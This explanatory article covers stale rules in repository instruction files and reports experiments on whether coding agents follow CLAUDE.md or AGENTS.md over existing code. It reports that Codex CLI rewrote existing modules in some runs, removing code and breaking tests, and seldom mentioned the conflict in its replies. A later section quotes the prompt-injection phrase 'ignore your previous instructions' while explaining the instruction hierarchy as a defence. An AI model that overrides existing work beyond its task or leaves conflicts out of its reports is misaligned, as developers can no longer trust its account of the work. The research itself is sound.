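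Some repositories have a second lockfile on purpose. OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant, uses pnpm-lock.yaml for its product, but its *dependency locking* page lists separate package-lock.json files for its release tools as exceptions. One of them is in a folder under `.github/release`, so it doesn't affect how to add a library to the product. A deliberate second lockfile is less usual at the top level of a project. In *pnpm and package-lock.json*, a post on a developer site, pnpm's creator Zoltan Kochan advises projects that commit pnpm-lock.yaml to remove other package managers' lockfiles.

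### What a count of violations can show

Rules about code can't be dated from a lockfile, but one can count violations at different times. Two of the bans that Ghimire and Damian followed read similarly, but violations fell for only one of them. Violations of the MUI ban, which includes the remark "we are actively removing it", fell by 44%, from 132 to 74. Violations of the ban on encoding/json, Go's standard JSON package, stayed at 107.

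For MUI, the wording and the count together make one explanation by far the best, which is that the rule states a target and a migration is under way. The count alone would be weaker evidence, because violations also fall when a team deletes an old feature for unrelated reasons or cleans up code that had drifted. The fall also doesn't show that the team will finish, since the last 74 imports may be in the parts that are hardest to change.

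The flat count for encoding/json could have several explanations. The team may not have started replacing the package, or may have given up. It may want the rule to apply only to new code, with no plan to change the old imports. Or nobody may follow the rule, and the project may not have needed much new JSON code.

Violation counts also usually stayed flat in this study, which followed the typical file for only about two months. Just 29 of the 7,480 commits that touched covered code removed a violation. Even imports of pkg/og, the folder "being phased out", stayed at 21. A flat count over two months is therefore weak evidence against a target rule. Small changes don't show much either, such as the rise from 30 to 31 for an import rule in pwndbg, a debugging tool.

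A better test is to look only at files that are newer than the rule:

```
# Which Go files are new since the rule?
git diff --diff-filter=A --name-only <rule-commit> HEAD -- '*.go'
```

If many of the new files handle JSON and none of them imports encoding/json, developers are applying the rule to new code, and the rule is a working target even though the total hasn't changed. If new files import the package as often as old ones, the rule has no visible effect, which is consistent with an abandoned target or a rule that people ignore. If no new file handles JSON, the test is inconclusive.

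### Intentions that the code does not record

All of this evidence shows what the code was like at various dates, but the diagnosis also depends on what the team wants. Ghimire and Damian take this distinction between *descriptive* architecture (what is) and *prescriptive* architecture (what should be) from a 1992 paper by Dewayne Perry and Alexander Wolf. A stale rule states an intention the team has given up. If the code has drifted from the rule, or the rule sets a target the code has not yet reached, the team still holds the intention but the code falls short of it.

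Git history is a fairly complete record of what changed in the code, but it includes intentions only where somebody wrote them down. Ghimire and Damian also cite Peter Naur, who argued in 1985 that much of the knowledge behind a program exists in its developers' heads and that nobody can put all of it in writing. For example, a search finds all 107 imports of the banned encoding/json package, but it doesn't show whether the team banned the package because it was slow or because it once caused a bug, or whether that reason applies to the old code. A commit message or design document may give the reason, but if none does, only the people on the team can explain it.

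A team's intentions can also change while the code stays the same. In an industrial study by Buckley and colleagues (2015), summarised by Ghimire and Damian, developers had removed fewer than half of the violations four months after a checking tool found them, and architects often changed the model of the architecture instead of the code. When a team accepts a violation in this way, the code no longer counts as drift, and a written rule that still forbids it is outdated. The team may have made that decision in a meeting, in which case no search of the repository would find it.

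### Half-finished migrations

A half-finished migration leaves both the old and the new practice in the code. Suppose nine packages in a repository use npm and six use pnpm. The rule "Use npm" is outdated if the team is moving to pnpm, but describes the goal if the team is moving to npm. The totals are the same in both cases, but the dates show the direction. If the six pnpm packages are the newest, or if all of them switched from npm in the past few months, the team is probably moving to pnpm.

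The library versions in a lockfile can also suggest whether a switch from npm to pnpm was deliberate. `pnpm import` creates pnpm-lock.yaml from package-lock.json and keeps the old file's versions where possible. If a pnpm lockfile from May 2026 contains the same year-old library versions as the npm lockfile, somebody probably converted the npm lockfile deliberately. A developer who ran `pnpm install` by accident would usually have got newer versions wherever package.json allowed them.

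Stalled migrations are harder to identify. If no package has been converted in either direction for a year, the history doesn't show whether the team is busy with other work or has given up. The last few conversions show which way the team was going, but not whether it still intends to finish.

### Two teams in one repository

Combined counts can also mislead when two teams share a repository. Suppose the web team installs with pnpm, the reporting team installs with npm, and the top-level instruction file contains "use npm". Practice looks inconsistent across the whole repository, as it would after years of drift, but each team is consistent within its own folder. The rule is too broad because it fits the reporting team but also covers the web team. Neither the rule's age nor the number of violations would reveal this.

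Running the same git commands on one folder at a time will usually show the pattern. For pnpm, pnpm-workspace.yaml lists the folders in the shared workspace, which all use one lockfile by default. If the reporting team's folder is not on that list and has its own package-lock.json, the split is probably intentional. Some repositories also have a CODEOWNERS file that names each folder's reviewers, who are the people to ask.

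### Recent commits written by agents

Recent commits are a poor guide to what a team wants now if agents wrote them with the disputed rule in their input. An agent that reads "use npm" will probably run npm whether the team still wants the rule or just forgot to delete it. The commit is about equally likely under either explanation, so it is little help in deciding between them.

This affects the 39% result in the table on the state of package-lock.json, where that file was present and still changing. The likelihoods there assumed that people were making the changes. If agents made them all by following the "use npm" line, the changes are evidence only that the line is still in the documented rules. The estimate should then return to roughly the 94% it was before anyone looked at package-lock.json. Ten such commits would be no stronger evidence than one, although they could easily persuade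 a reader, or another agent, that the project really uses npm.

Human review adds some evidence, but not much if the reviewer ignored the lockfile. GitHub collapses generated files like this one by default in pull requests.

To identify commits by agents, Ghimire and Damian looked for traces in commit messages (such as a line crediting Claude as co-author), account names, and associated pull requests. Of the 1,728 agent-assisted commits they found, 1,332 had a trace in the commit message, so a search of messages alone would have missed 23%. A closer look at a sample of 53 commits that their method had classed as other work found a trace of an agent in three, and some agents leave no trace at all.

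In three of the projects, agent-assisted commits introduced both a rule and some of the code that broke it, so neither clearly shows what a person wanted. Commits older than the rule and changes people made that go against it are better evidence, because the rule cannot have caused either.

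## Which do coding agents follow when a rule and the code disagree?

In experiments published in 2026, coding agents usually followed the written rule, even when all the existing code did something else and the rule led to worse code. When no rule covered a point, they tended to copy existing code, especially the code closest to their change. The main experiments tested ways of writing code, not choices of tool, so they don't settle the npm example directly, but they suggest that an agent whose instruction file contains "use npm" would probably run npm in the pnpm project.

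### When all the existing code contradicts the rule

In the most direct test, Xu and Wu built 40 small Python projects, each with three to eight working modules, passing tests, an instruction file and a request for a new feature. Adding the feature required four or five choices between two conventions, such as print() or logging for messages. For each choice, the existing code consistently used one convention and the instruction file prescribed the other. The request described only what the feature had to do.

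The projects covered 16 kinds of choice, each in both directions. For example, some projects used logging while the file prescribed print(), and others used print() while the file prescribed logging. This design keeps a model's default preference for one option from biasing the results towards either the file or the code.

Xu and Wu tested Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Codex CLI with GPT-6 Sol. Each agent worked on every project twice with an ordinary set-up and twice with one extra sentence in the user-level file, for a total of 320 runs. A script checked whether each choice in the new code matched the instruction file, the existing code or neither.

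In the ordinary set-up, 649 of 720 choices (90.1%) matched the instruction file and 4.2% matched the existing code. Choices matched the file 93.9% of the time with Codex CLI and 86.4% of the time with Claude Code.

The two agents differed much more in what they told the user. Claude Code mentioned the conflict in its final reply in 79 of 80 runs, yet 86.2% of its choices in those runs matched CLAUDE.md. One reply listed four modules that "still use logging, pathlib, str.format() and absolute imports" and described this as going against the file. Claude Code had noticed the difference but treated the code as wrong.

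Codex CLI mentioned the conflict in only 2 of its 80 runs. In 20 runs it rewrote existing code to match the instruction file, removing a median of 198 lines from nine files. Xu and Wu then restored the original tests, which failed in 17 of these 20 runs. In the kanbanlite project, Codex CLI replaced an enumeration (a fixed set of named values) called Column with plain strings, as AGENTS.md prescribed, and the tests could no longer import Column.

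Codex CLI worked on each of the 40 projects twice in this set-up. It rewrote code in 20 of the 24 runs on 12 of the projects and in none of the 56 runs on the other 28. Something about the projects probably set off the rewriting, but it isn't clear what. In the 60 runs without a rewrite, Codex CLI followed the file, didn't mention the conflict, and passed every test. A developer who relied on the tests and the final reply would have had no sign that the new code differed from the rest.

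Claude Code had two exceptions, which Xu and Wu label Money and Configuration. It followed the file in fewer than half of its choices in these two categories, which account for about half or more of all its departures from the file. One possible reason is that new code has to exchange amounts and settings with the existing modules, so using a different format can break the feature, whereas adding a print() call next to a logging call breaks nothing. Xu and Wu did not test this explanation, and Codex CLI showed no such exceptions.

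### One sentence that reversed the result

The extra sentence in the user-level file applied when "a repository's documentation and its existing code disagree". It told the agent to "follow the conventions used in the existing code" and to point out, in its final reply, each inconsistency it had found.

| | Ordinary set-up | With the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Choices that matched the existing code | 4.2% | 91.4% |
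| Claude Code runs that named the conflict | 79 of 80 | 80 of 80 |
| Codex CLI runs that named the conflict | 2 of 80 | 80 of 80 |
| Runs that rewrote existing code | 20 of 160 | 0 of 160 |
| Runs that passed all tests | 89.4% | 100% |

With the sentence, Claude Code matched the code in 94.4% of its choices, up from 7.5%, and Codex CLI in 88.3%, up from 0.8%. Both agents could therefore find and copy the code's convention, but in the ordinary set-up they mostly did not. Codex CLI also listed conflicts in every run once it was asked to in that sentence, so it could detect the conflicts it had rarely mentioned.

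The sentence combines a request to follow the code with a request to list inconsistencies, and the experiment can't separate their effects. The first request is the obvious cause of the new choices, but the second may also have made the agents compare the file and the code more carefully.

The study has other limits. In all 40 projects the instruction file was outdated by design, so following the code was always right. An agent given this sentence would presumably also follow the code where it had drifted from a good rule or had not yet met a goal the rule set, but Xu and Wu did not test those cases. The existing code was also perfectly consistent, which is rare in large projects. The agents worked unattended, so they had no one to ask.

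### When the rule prescribes worse code

*The Working Set of a Coding Agent*, published two months before Xu and Wu's paper, includes an experiment that rules out the possibility that an agent follows a rule just because the rule is sensible.

The researchers put ten engineering rules in a repository file called STYLE.md. Harnesses don't load a file of this name automatically, so the agent has to open it. Existing modules contradicted either four of the rules or all ten. The agent then wrote a series of handlers, which are functions that each process one kind of request. It received each task only after finishing the previous one, so it couldn't read all the tasks at once and write every handler from a single template.

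In all 39 trials, the agents followed STYLE.md on every point where it disagreed with the code. The trials used three models in one harness and a fourth in another. With a sample this size, the true rate of compliance could still be as low as about 91%. The agents did not shift towards the code as the tasks went on, and they never edited STYLE.md or the code to remove the contradiction.

In some of these trials, the researchers made STYLE.md prescribe the worse practice while the code showed the better one. The agents still followed the file. They stored money as floating-point numbers, recorded times without a time zone, and read fields from incoming data in a way that causes an error if a field is missing. A model would be very unlikely to choose all three by itself.

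Claude Code's exception for money in Xu and Wu's experiment therefore does not hold generally. The two studies used different models and tasks, either of which could explain the difference in results.

A separate comparison measured how much harm a bad standard does. In all three conditions the existing code showed the better practice, and only the written standard varied. Each condition had ten trials of twelve tasks.

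| What the agent had besides the code | Decisions scored | Written the better way |
|---|---|---|
| A standard that agreed with the code | 1,125 | 100% |
| No standard | 1,065 | 33% |
| A standard that prescribed the worse practice | 1,195 | 0% |

All ten trials with the good standard reached 100%, and all ten with the bad one stayed at zero. The bad standard was therefore worse than no standard, because it removed even the limited benefit that agents had apparently drawn from the code. This finding applies to rules that prescribe a worse practice. Many outdated rules prescribe one that is only different, and following them makes the code inconsistent.

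These tasks also drew attention to the standard. The researchers say they had to rebuild the condition without a standard because its tasks still told the agent to reread the missing file. Where there was a standard, the tasks evidently pointed the agent to it, which made it much more prominent than one line in an instruction file. Xu and Wu's prompts contained only the feature request, so their experiment doesn't have this weakness.

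### What agents copy when no rule covers the point

Agents wrote the better form in only 33% of decisions when they had the code alone, which suggests that existing code is a weak guide. *Precedent or Intent?* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), the largest of the three studies, suggests the opposite. It ran 5,625 trials with two Claude models in Claude Code and two GPT models in Codex CLI.

In the main part of the study, the agent had to add an endpoint (an address where a web service answers a particular kind of request) to a small task manager. Zhu and colleagues chose six points on which two ways of writing the code work equally well. For example, the service can return a task's ID as a number or as a string. Hidden tests accepted either version.

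The researchers first removed all existing endpoints to see what agents do without examples. The four agents had the same preference on all six points and followed it in 359 of 360 runs. The researchers then put back six endpoints that all used the opposite style, and the agents copied that style, again in 359 of 360 runs. For example, without examples to copy, the agents used a lookup table to translate priority codes into labels in 59 of 60 runs. When every existing endpoint used a chain of if-statements, the agents never used a lookup table.

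Not all examples had the same influence. Three of the six endpoints dealt with tasks, like the new one, and three dealt with projects. When the two groups disagreed, agents almost always sided with the task files:

- If only the three task files used a given style, agents adopted that style in 347 of 360 runs (96%).
- If only the three project files used it, agents adopted it in 13 of 360 runs (4%).

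Zhu and colleagues examined 45 runs in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the project files in its context. In 22 of the transcripts, the model explicitly discussed the difference in ID format. The new endpoint still followed the task files, so the agents were not simply failing to open the project files. The task files matched the new endpoint in both subject and place in the repository, so the experiment doesn't show which of these made the difference.

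When the task files disagreed, agents adopted a style in 21% of runs if one of the three files used it and in 49% if two did. It also mattered which files used the style. With GPT-6 Sol, moving two examples of string IDs to different task files raised adoption from 0 of 15 runs to 15 of 15. Sonnet 4.6 adopted a naming style in 11 of 15 runs when the only example was in the file that lists tasks, but in none when the other two files each had an example. Nobody has explained why the listing file mattered so much, and a repeat with Claude Opus 4.8 found no clear effect of placement. In a codebase with mixed styles, counting the modules that use each style is therefore a poor way to predict which one an agent will copy.

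Zhu and colleagues repeated part of the test in four open-source projects written in Python, Go and TypeScript, after rewriting the existing handlers in a chosen style. Agents copied the nearby handlers' error handling in all 945 working solutions that the researchers could classify. They were less consistent about response format. When the nearby handlers wrapped their output in a field called "data", agents did the same in 148 of 210 runs (70%), but Sonnet 4.6 did so in none of its 30 runs on the Go project.

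### Adding a written rule to the same code

The next part of the study brought rules and code into conflict. All existing endpoints used one style, and Zhu and colleagues tried different ways of getting agents to use the other. A run counted as a success if the new code passed the tests and used the requested style.

| What the task description added | Successes |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 of 60 |
| A code example in the requested style | 38 of 60 |
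| A written rule | 59 of 60 |
| Both | 60 of 60 |

The code example worked every time with GPT-6 Sol but was unreliable with Sonnet 4.6. Sonnet always switched to string IDs after reading a rule but never after seeing an example. In a separate test, the researchers moved the rule from the task description to CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md, and it worked in 60 of 60 runs in either place.

They then tested a rule in the instruction files of the four open-source projects that required agents to wrap output in "data", although the nearby handlers all returned it unwrapped. Successes rose from 0 of 120 runs to 117 of 120. The three failures were all Sonnet 4.6 runs on the same project, and in one of them the agent followed the rule but failed a test. Agents also return unwrapped output when they have no examples, so the rule here overrode both the existing code and the models' default.

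The written rule in the task-description test also stated that it took precedence over the existing handlers, an advantage that rules in a typical instruction file lack. Xu and Wu's results suggest that agents don't need this statement to follow a written rule. Their project files used plain lines such as "Report warnings and status messages with print()", and agents still followed the file in 90.1% of choices.

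Together, the three studies support a rough order of influence. Agents usually follow a written rule if there is one. If there isn't, they tend to copy nearby code, and if there is no nearby code to copy either, they fall back on the model's own preference. The tendency to copy nearby code is the least certain part of this order, because of the 33% figure.

### Why one study found 33% and another 359 of 360

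Both figures are for agents that had consistent existing code and no written rule about the choice in question. The experiments differed in several other ways.

| | Zhu and colleagues | *The Working Set of a Coding Agent* |
|---|---|---|
| Request to follow existing conventions | Yes | None reported |
| Choices tested at once | One | Ten |
| Tasks in a row | One | Twelve |
| Where the examples were | In every existing endpoint, including three for the same resource | In existing modules that the agent could read |
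| Result | Copied the code in 359 of 360 runs | Matched the code in 33% of 1,065 decisions |

The wording of the request is probably the most important difference. Zhu and colleagues told agents in the task description to follow the conventions of the existing code, although they did not mention the choice being tested. A similar written instruction in Xu and Wu's experiment was enough to make agents follow the code against an explicit rule. The result of 359 of 360 therefore shows what agents do when asked to match the existing code. Agents that receive only a feature request may follow the existing code less often.

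Placement may also have contributed. If the modules in the other experiment had little to do with the new handlers, agents may have given them little weight, as they did with the project files. But the comparison isn't exact, because the project files always competed with task files that did the opposite. The 4% therefore doesn't show how much influence the project files would have had without a closer example.

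The long series of tasks could have made an early departure from the code permanent. Once an agent has written its first handler in the worse style, that handler is the closest example for the second. If agents copy nearby code, they may copy their own handler eleven more times. The researchers did not report results that would test this. If it happened, the 1,065 decisions are far from independent and the 33% is less precise than it looks.

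The 33% also has no baseline. Every condition included example code, so it is unknown how often these agents would have written the better form unprompted. The existing code had a considerable effect if that rate is 10%, but none if it is 33%.

Agents seem to copy existing code reliably when it is consistent and closely related to the task, and when they are asked to be consistent with it. Otherwise, the rate is probably lower and depends on the convention. In open-source projects, for example, agents wrapped responses only 70% of the time, even though the pattern was visible and uniform in the neighboring handlers.

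### Evidence that agents copy code against a written rule

Some writers on coding agents describe the opposite problem. In the ContextCov paper, Sharma says that agents often break documented standards "by imitating local patterns". Example scenarios based on the instruction file for the code editor VS Code accompany this remark. Sharma developed them by asking an agent how it would handle various tasks, and presents them as illustrations, not as a controlled test.

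In the same paper, Sharma gave an agent an AGENTS.md file for each of 12 Python projects and ran it on 300 tasks. With only the file to guide it, the agent's final patch broke none of the checkable rules in 67.0% of tasks. This figure and the 90.1% in Xu and Wu's experiment measure different things. Sharma's projects had about 66 automatic checks each on average, and a single violation was enough to fail a patch. The average patch had 0.62 violations, so the agent must have complied with most of the rules that applied.

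The agent may still have broken some rules by imitating code already in the projects. Sharma's checks flagged 5,435 places where that code appeared to break the rules, and human reviewers judged about 83% of a sample of these flags to be correct, so the agent had plenty of bad examples to copy. To test this explanation, we would need to know whether the new violations occurred near the old ones, which Sharma did not examine.

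*Leveraging Codex in an Agent-First World*, a summary of OpenAI's account of building a product with Codex agents, contains a similar observation: "Agents replicate patterns that already exist, good or bad." The team at first spent about a fifth of its time cleaning up low-quality generated code by hand, then wrote its standards into the repository and automated the clean-up. This account is second-hand and doesn't specify whether agents copied bad patterns that a written rule already prohibited. It fits the controlled experiments well if the rules came later.

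*Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (McMillan, 2026) provides the best evidence of agents neglecting a written rule. McMillan used a CLAUDE.md file to instruct Claude Code to begin every new or changed function with the comment `// @tracked`. No existing function had this comment, and without the rule the agents never wrote it. With the rule, Claude Sonnet 4.6 added the comment to only 60 to 68% of functions in the main comparisons. This rate did not detectably change with the length of the instruction file, the position of the rule, or the addition of a second file that prohibited such comments inside functions.

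Two results are consistent with agents copying existing code. Compliance was lowest, at 45.1%, in the only task that mainly involved changing existing code, compared with 71.3% in a task of similar size that involved writing new code. Compliance was also 11 percentage points lower in a larger project. But these tasks and projects differed in many other ways, and McMillan warns against concluding that changing existing code lowers compliance.

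The `// @tracked` rule was also unusual because it requires an extra line that the code works without, so an agent can break it just by leaving something out. In a typical convention conflict, the agent has to write something, either print() or a logging call, and the rule specifies which. The result may reflect how reliably agents carry out small repetitive duties more than whether they prefer code to rules.

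Compliance also fell as sessions went on. With each further function the agent wrote, the odds of including the comment (the probability of including it divided by the probability of omitting it) fell by 5.6% on average. At that rate, an agent that started with a 70% chance of including the comment would have about a 57% chance ten functions later.

The results behind this average vary widely. In runs with at least one omission, the agent typically first left out the comment at the fourth function, and it still added the comment to 55% of the functions after that. One of the three longer tasks showed no overall decline. In the other two, compliance fell steeply in interface component files, from 98% to 14% in one task, but stayed high in page and layout files. The agent could have produced this pattern by copying its own most recent component files, since each omission would add an example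 without the comment. McMillan did not test this explanation and leaves the cause open.

*The Working Set of a Coding Agent* found no decline. The agent was given sixteen rules once at the start, followed by up to 96 unrelated tasks in a row. In all seven trials, it followed every rule to the end without rereading them. A long session therefore doesn't by itself cause agents to abandon written rules. The decline in McMillan's data may have more to do with writing many functions within a single task, or with a rule that is easy to omit. The model may also matter, since Sonnet 4.6 is older than the Sonnet 5.5 that Xu and Wu tested.

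## Why does the written rule usually win?

Nobody has yet shown why coding agents usually follow a written rule when the code contradicts it. In Xu and Wu's explanation, the most developed so far, the model receives the rule as an instruction and the code as tool output, and training has taught it to give instructions priority. The documentation of both harnesses supports the claim that rules and code reach the model this way. It is less certain that this priority extends to coding conventions, and other experiments suggest that the form of a rule also matters.

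### What the model receives

A model works from one long input, which the harness assembles and extends during the session. Suppose a developer asks Claude Code to add a date-handling library to the pnpm project whose instruction file contains "use npm". The main parts of the input arrive in this order:

1. The system prompt, in which the maker of the harness describes how the agent should work.
2. A message with the developer's user-level file, followed by the project's instruction file.
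3. The developer's request.
4. The result of each tool call, including the text of any file the agent opens.

Messages have roles, such as system or user, that mark where they come from. According to Anthropic's documentation, CLAUDE.md arrives "as a user message after the system prompt", so the line "use npm" has the same role as the developer's own request. The agent sees the lockfile's name only if it lists the folder, and the contents only if it opens the file. An agent that did neither would run `npm install` without seeing any evidence against the rule. But in Xu and Wu's experiment, Claude Code named the conflict in almost every run, so ignorance can't explain its results.

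Claude Code also puts its own introduction before the file. Xu and Wu quote it as opening with "Codebase and user instructions are shown below" and including the phrases "OVERRIDE any default behavior" and "MUST follow them exactly as written". "User Instructions as an Override Layer", a chapter of an online book about Claude Code, quotes the same opening from the program's source code. The chapter places the introduction in the system prompt, but this conflicts with Anthropic's documentation. The website Automation Switch reports that the file also comes with a reminder that the context "may or may not be" relevant. If so, the introduction is less one-sided than its capitalized words suggest.

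The harness doesn't force the model to follow written rules. Anthropic describes CLAUDE.md as "context, not enforced configuration" and says anything that must always happen should go in a hook, a command that the harness itself runs at a fixed point. When a rule such as "use npm" wins, it is therefore because of how the model responds to it.

Codex CLI uses a similar order with more layers. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the input as of January 2026. The input begins with a system message, the list of tools and general instructions for the model. These are followed by a message about file permissions, a user message with the collected instructions, a note of the current folder, and the request. Bolin explains that a role indicates how much weight the content should have, and ranks the roles from highest to lowest as system, developer, user and assistant. File contents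 come back later as a separate type of item, which has no role in his example.

Xu and Wu add that Codex CLI puts the text of AGENTS.md inside a tag named INSTRUCTIONS, without an emphatic introduction like Claude Code's. Codex CLI still followed the file more often than Claude Code did, so strong wording around the file isn't needed to make an agent follow it, though it may still influence Claude Code.

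Other harnesses probably have a similar division. Barbaste and colleagues found that the eleven systems they studied get context by deterministic methods, such as searching code as text and automatically finding Markdown instruction files.

Some rules load later than the list above shows. Claude Code loads a subfolder's instruction file only when the agent works with another file in that subfolder, so the model may already have read some of the code. A rule can also stay in the input after a developer deletes it, because Claude Code doesn't reread CLAUDE.md on every turn, according to Anthropic's support article *Give Claude context*. If the developer removes "use npm", the model normally keeps the old line until the developer opens the file through the `/memory` command, condenses the conversation with `/compact`, or starts a new session.

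When Claude Code condenses a conversation, it reloads the project's main CLAUDE.md from disk, while the condensed version may omit details of the code the agent read earlier. This may give the written rule an advantage in long sessions, but it is unlikely to explain the results from the small projects in the experiments.

### Why models rank tool output lower

Tool output, such as a web page or source file, can contain text written by strangers. In a prompt injection attack, that text includes an instruction, such as "ignore your previous instructions", meant to make an agent serve the attacker. One defence is an *instruction hierarchy*, a ranking of sources that determines which instruction a model should follow when two conflict.

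*The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) introduced a way of training models to prioritise instructions from privileged sources. According to Xu and Wu, models trained this way learn to follow system and user messages ahead of text that tools return. Xu and Wu also cite OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's description of how its models should behave, which gives tool output no authority of its own. They report that a training dataset released in 2026 strengthens the same ordering.

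Text without authority can still influence an agent. Xu and Wu note that an agent without a relevant instruction may follow a tool's suggestion, such as a fix proposed in an error message. The hierarchy therefore fits the general pattern in the experiments, where agents usually followed a rule if there was one and often copied existing code otherwise.

However, the hierarchy ranks instructions, and ordinary code doesn't contain any. A line such as `logger.info("saved")` is evidence that somebody used logging, but it isn't an instruction to use it. An agent could reject every planted command and still conclude from forty modules that the print() rule is out of date. The hierarchy explains why agents follow that rule only if training against planted commands also taught models to give less weight to what files reveal about a project's habits. This is possible, since training often affects behaviour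 beyond the cases it covers, but none of the experiments on rules and code has tested it.

### How well the evidence supports Xu and Wu's argument

Xu and Wu's argument has three premises:

- Instruction files often describe the code in the form of commands, and a line keeps that form after the code changes.
- Harnesses deliver the instruction file as an instruction and the code as tool output.
- Models learn in training to rank instructions above tool output.

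If all three are true, an outdated description keeps the priority of an instruction, while the current code has the lower priority of tool output.

The premise about delivery is the most secure. The premise about commands is true of many lines, but the argument may not depend on it much. Xu and Wu also believe that current training treats descriptions in an instruction file as instructions. If they are right, "This project uses print() for messages" would override the code's existing practice as easily as "Use print() for messages".

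The evidence for the premise about training is incomplete. The Model Spec covers OpenAI's models, so it doesn't establish how Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 5.5. Xu and Wu also cite a finding that agents follow rules in project files ahead of rules in tool descriptions, which explain in advance what a tool does and how to use it. But the contents of a source file are tool output, and a model might treat tool output quite differently from a tool description.

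Xu and Wu predicted from these premises that agents would follow the file even after noticing the conflict, and that a sentence giving the code priority would reverse the outcome. Both predictions came true, but most of the rival explanations lead to the same predictions. The added sentence was a command in a user message, and it named both the exact situation and the source that should win. An agent that follows the clearest relevant command, wherever it appears, would have changed its behaviour too.

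The reversal is therefore strong evidence that a written statement can redirect agents, but it doesn't show that the statement worked because of the channel it came through. Testing that would require sending the same statement through a different channel.

### Results that delivery alone does not explain

Zhu and colleagues put both a written rule and a code example in the task description. If being in the user's message were enough to make a model follow guidance, the example should have worked about as well as the rule. It did with GPT-6 Sol but not with Claude Sonnet 4.6, so how much it matters whether guidance is a rule or an example seems to depend on the model.

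Sonnet's choices about ID format are the hardest to reconcile with a simple ranking of channels. In an earlier part of the study, the file that lists tasks used string IDs and the other five files used numbers. That one file led Sonnet to write string IDs in 10 of 15 runs. When all six files used numbers and the task description contained a snippet with a string ID, Sonnet wrote string IDs in none of 15 runs. The example in a repository file had more influence than the example in a user message, although the user message should rank higher.

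The task description may explain part of this difference. In the earlier part, it asked agents to follow the existing code's conventions, which gave the files some of the user's authority. If the later test kept that request, the snippet would also have been at a disadvantage, because it came with no statement that it took precedence.

In *The Working Set of a Coding Agent*, the agents followed the written rules in STYLE.md on every disputed point, even though they probably opened that file with a tool, just as they opened the code. On its own, this would suggest that a rule can win without being given to the agent as an instruction.

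However, the tasks apparently told the agents to reread STYLE.md, which may have given the file some of its authority. A script in the workspace released the tasks one at a time, so they too probably reached the model as tool output. The agents carried them out, presumably because the opening prompt had told them to use the script. When a user directs an agent to a source, the agent may treat it as an instruction, whatever channel it comes through. The researchers leave open whether the agents followed the standard because of its authority, its form as prose instead of code, or the order in which they read the standard and the code.

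### Rival explanations

The written rule may win because it is worded as a command, and models have been trained extensively to carry out commands. They may follow "Report status messages with print()" wherever they find it. Researchers could test this by rewording the rule as a description and checking whether agents follow it less often, but none of the three studies did this.

A written rule is explicit about the choice it governs, whereas a reader has to infer conventions from code. A module that uses logging also has a certain indentation, naming style and way of handling errors, and any of these might be a convention or an accident. In Xu and Wu's results, both agents usually matched the code's conventions once they were told to in the added sentence, which counts against the idea that rules win because agents notice them more easily.

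Explicitness could still matter because a written rule is better evidence of what the team wants than the existing code is. Claude Code described the existing modules as going against CLAUDE.md, and a new employee might do the same. On this view, the agent infers that the team wants the rule followed, which is correct if the code has drifted from the rule and wrong if the rule is stale. The channel would matter only as a sign that somebody meant the text as guidance.

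Zhu and colleagues stated in their task-description rule that it took precedence over existing code. This may be why the rule worked better than the example, but they did not test the rule without that statement. Codex CLI's results show that agents can follow a rule over the code without such a statement. Claude Code's introduction gives the rules priority over "default behavior", but it is unclear whether that includes copying existing code.

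Some Codex setups may include more guidance of this kind. A page about AGENTS.md in what appears to be a copy of the Codex repository describes an optional feature that adds text on the scope and precedence of instruction files. The command that Xu and Wu published doesn't turn this feature on.

Reading order alone is not why the written rule usually wins. OpenAI's *Custom instructions with AGENTS.md* explains that files closer to the current folder override earlier ones "because they appear later in the combined prompt". But if later text always won, the code would beat the rule, since agents usually read the code last. The sentence in Xu and Wu's experiment would also have failed, because it was in the user-level file, which comes before the project file.

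Models don't follow a simple order of priority when two written rules conflict, either. *Harness-IF* (Huang, Que and colleagues, 2026) placed contradictory rules in different parts of the input and ran 916 trials with nine older models. The user's request came last in the input but only tied with the project file and the system prompt. All three ranked ahead of tool descriptions and skill descriptions. The test used only four pairs of rules, and the complete ordering appeared in only six of the nine models individually.

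The opposite idea, that earlier text wins, fits Xu and Wu's results better, because the rules came before the code and the added sentence came before the rules. But Sonnet often ignored the code example in Zhu and colleagues' task description, even though it also came before the existing code, so order may contribute but can't be the whole explanation.

### An experiment that would separate the explanations

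The most informative test would deliver the same rule as tool output and the same code as a user message. Xu and Wu's 40 projects would suit it because each already has a rule that contradicts consistent code. The table shows the expected results if only the channel matters, and if only the form of a written rule matters.

| Rule arrives as | Code arrives as | Only the channel matters | Only the form matters |
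|---|---|---|---|
| User message | Tool output | Rule wins | Rule wins |
| Tool output | Tool output | No consistent winner | Rule wins |
| User message | User message | No consistent winner | Rule wins |
| Tool output | User message | Code wins | Rule wins |

A rough version of the experiment is possible with unmodified Claude Code. To deliver the rule as tool output, the experimenter can put it in a file that the harness doesn't load. To deliver the code in a user message, they can import its file by adding a line to CLAUDE.md with the @ sign and the file's path, a feature that Anthropic documents. The imported code would come under Claude Code's emphatic introduction, so a purpose-built harness without this text would give a cleaner result.

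The harness should show the agent both sources in every run, so that failing to open a file isn't mistaken for deciding to ignore it. The request should mention neither source. A separate condition could tell the agent to consult the file with the rule, to measure how much more weight the agent gives a source when the user points to it.

To test the other explanations, the experimenter would vary three more things within each row of the table:

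- the form of the guidance: a command, a description or a code example
- whether it includes a statement that it takes precedence over existing code
- whether the model receives the guidance or the existing code first

This gives 48 combinations. With one run per project, each agent would need 1,920 runs, about a third of the number of trials in Zhu and colleagues' study.

Results near 0% or 100% could hide smaller effects. When Zhu and colleagues compared a rule in the task description with the same rule in an instruction file, both worked every time, but the data are still compatible with a difference of about six percentage points. A difference would be easier to detect in Claude Code's two exceptions, money and configuration.

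## What happens when a rule names a command or folder that no longer exists?

When an instruction file names a missing command or folder, an agent can discover the error by trying the command or path. Mehtiyev and colleagues tested how two Claude models handle this. The models often tried the old path when their task depended on it, but they nearly always recovered within a few steps and fixed the bug they were working on. They seldom told the user about the wrong line and never corrected it.

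### How a broken reference differs from a convention conflict

Checking the repository is enough to show that a rule names a command or folder that no longer exists. For example, if an instruction file listed `npm run test:unit` and the project had renamed that script, npm would stop with an error, whichever package manager the team prefers. In a convention conflict, by contrast, both ways of writing the code work, so somebody has to decide which one the team wants.

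Checking the repository can even resolve a contradiction between two written rules. In aghub, a project written in Rust, one instruction file lists a folder that no longer exists as the place for new agents' code, and a second file lists the current location. Listing the folders shows which file is right.

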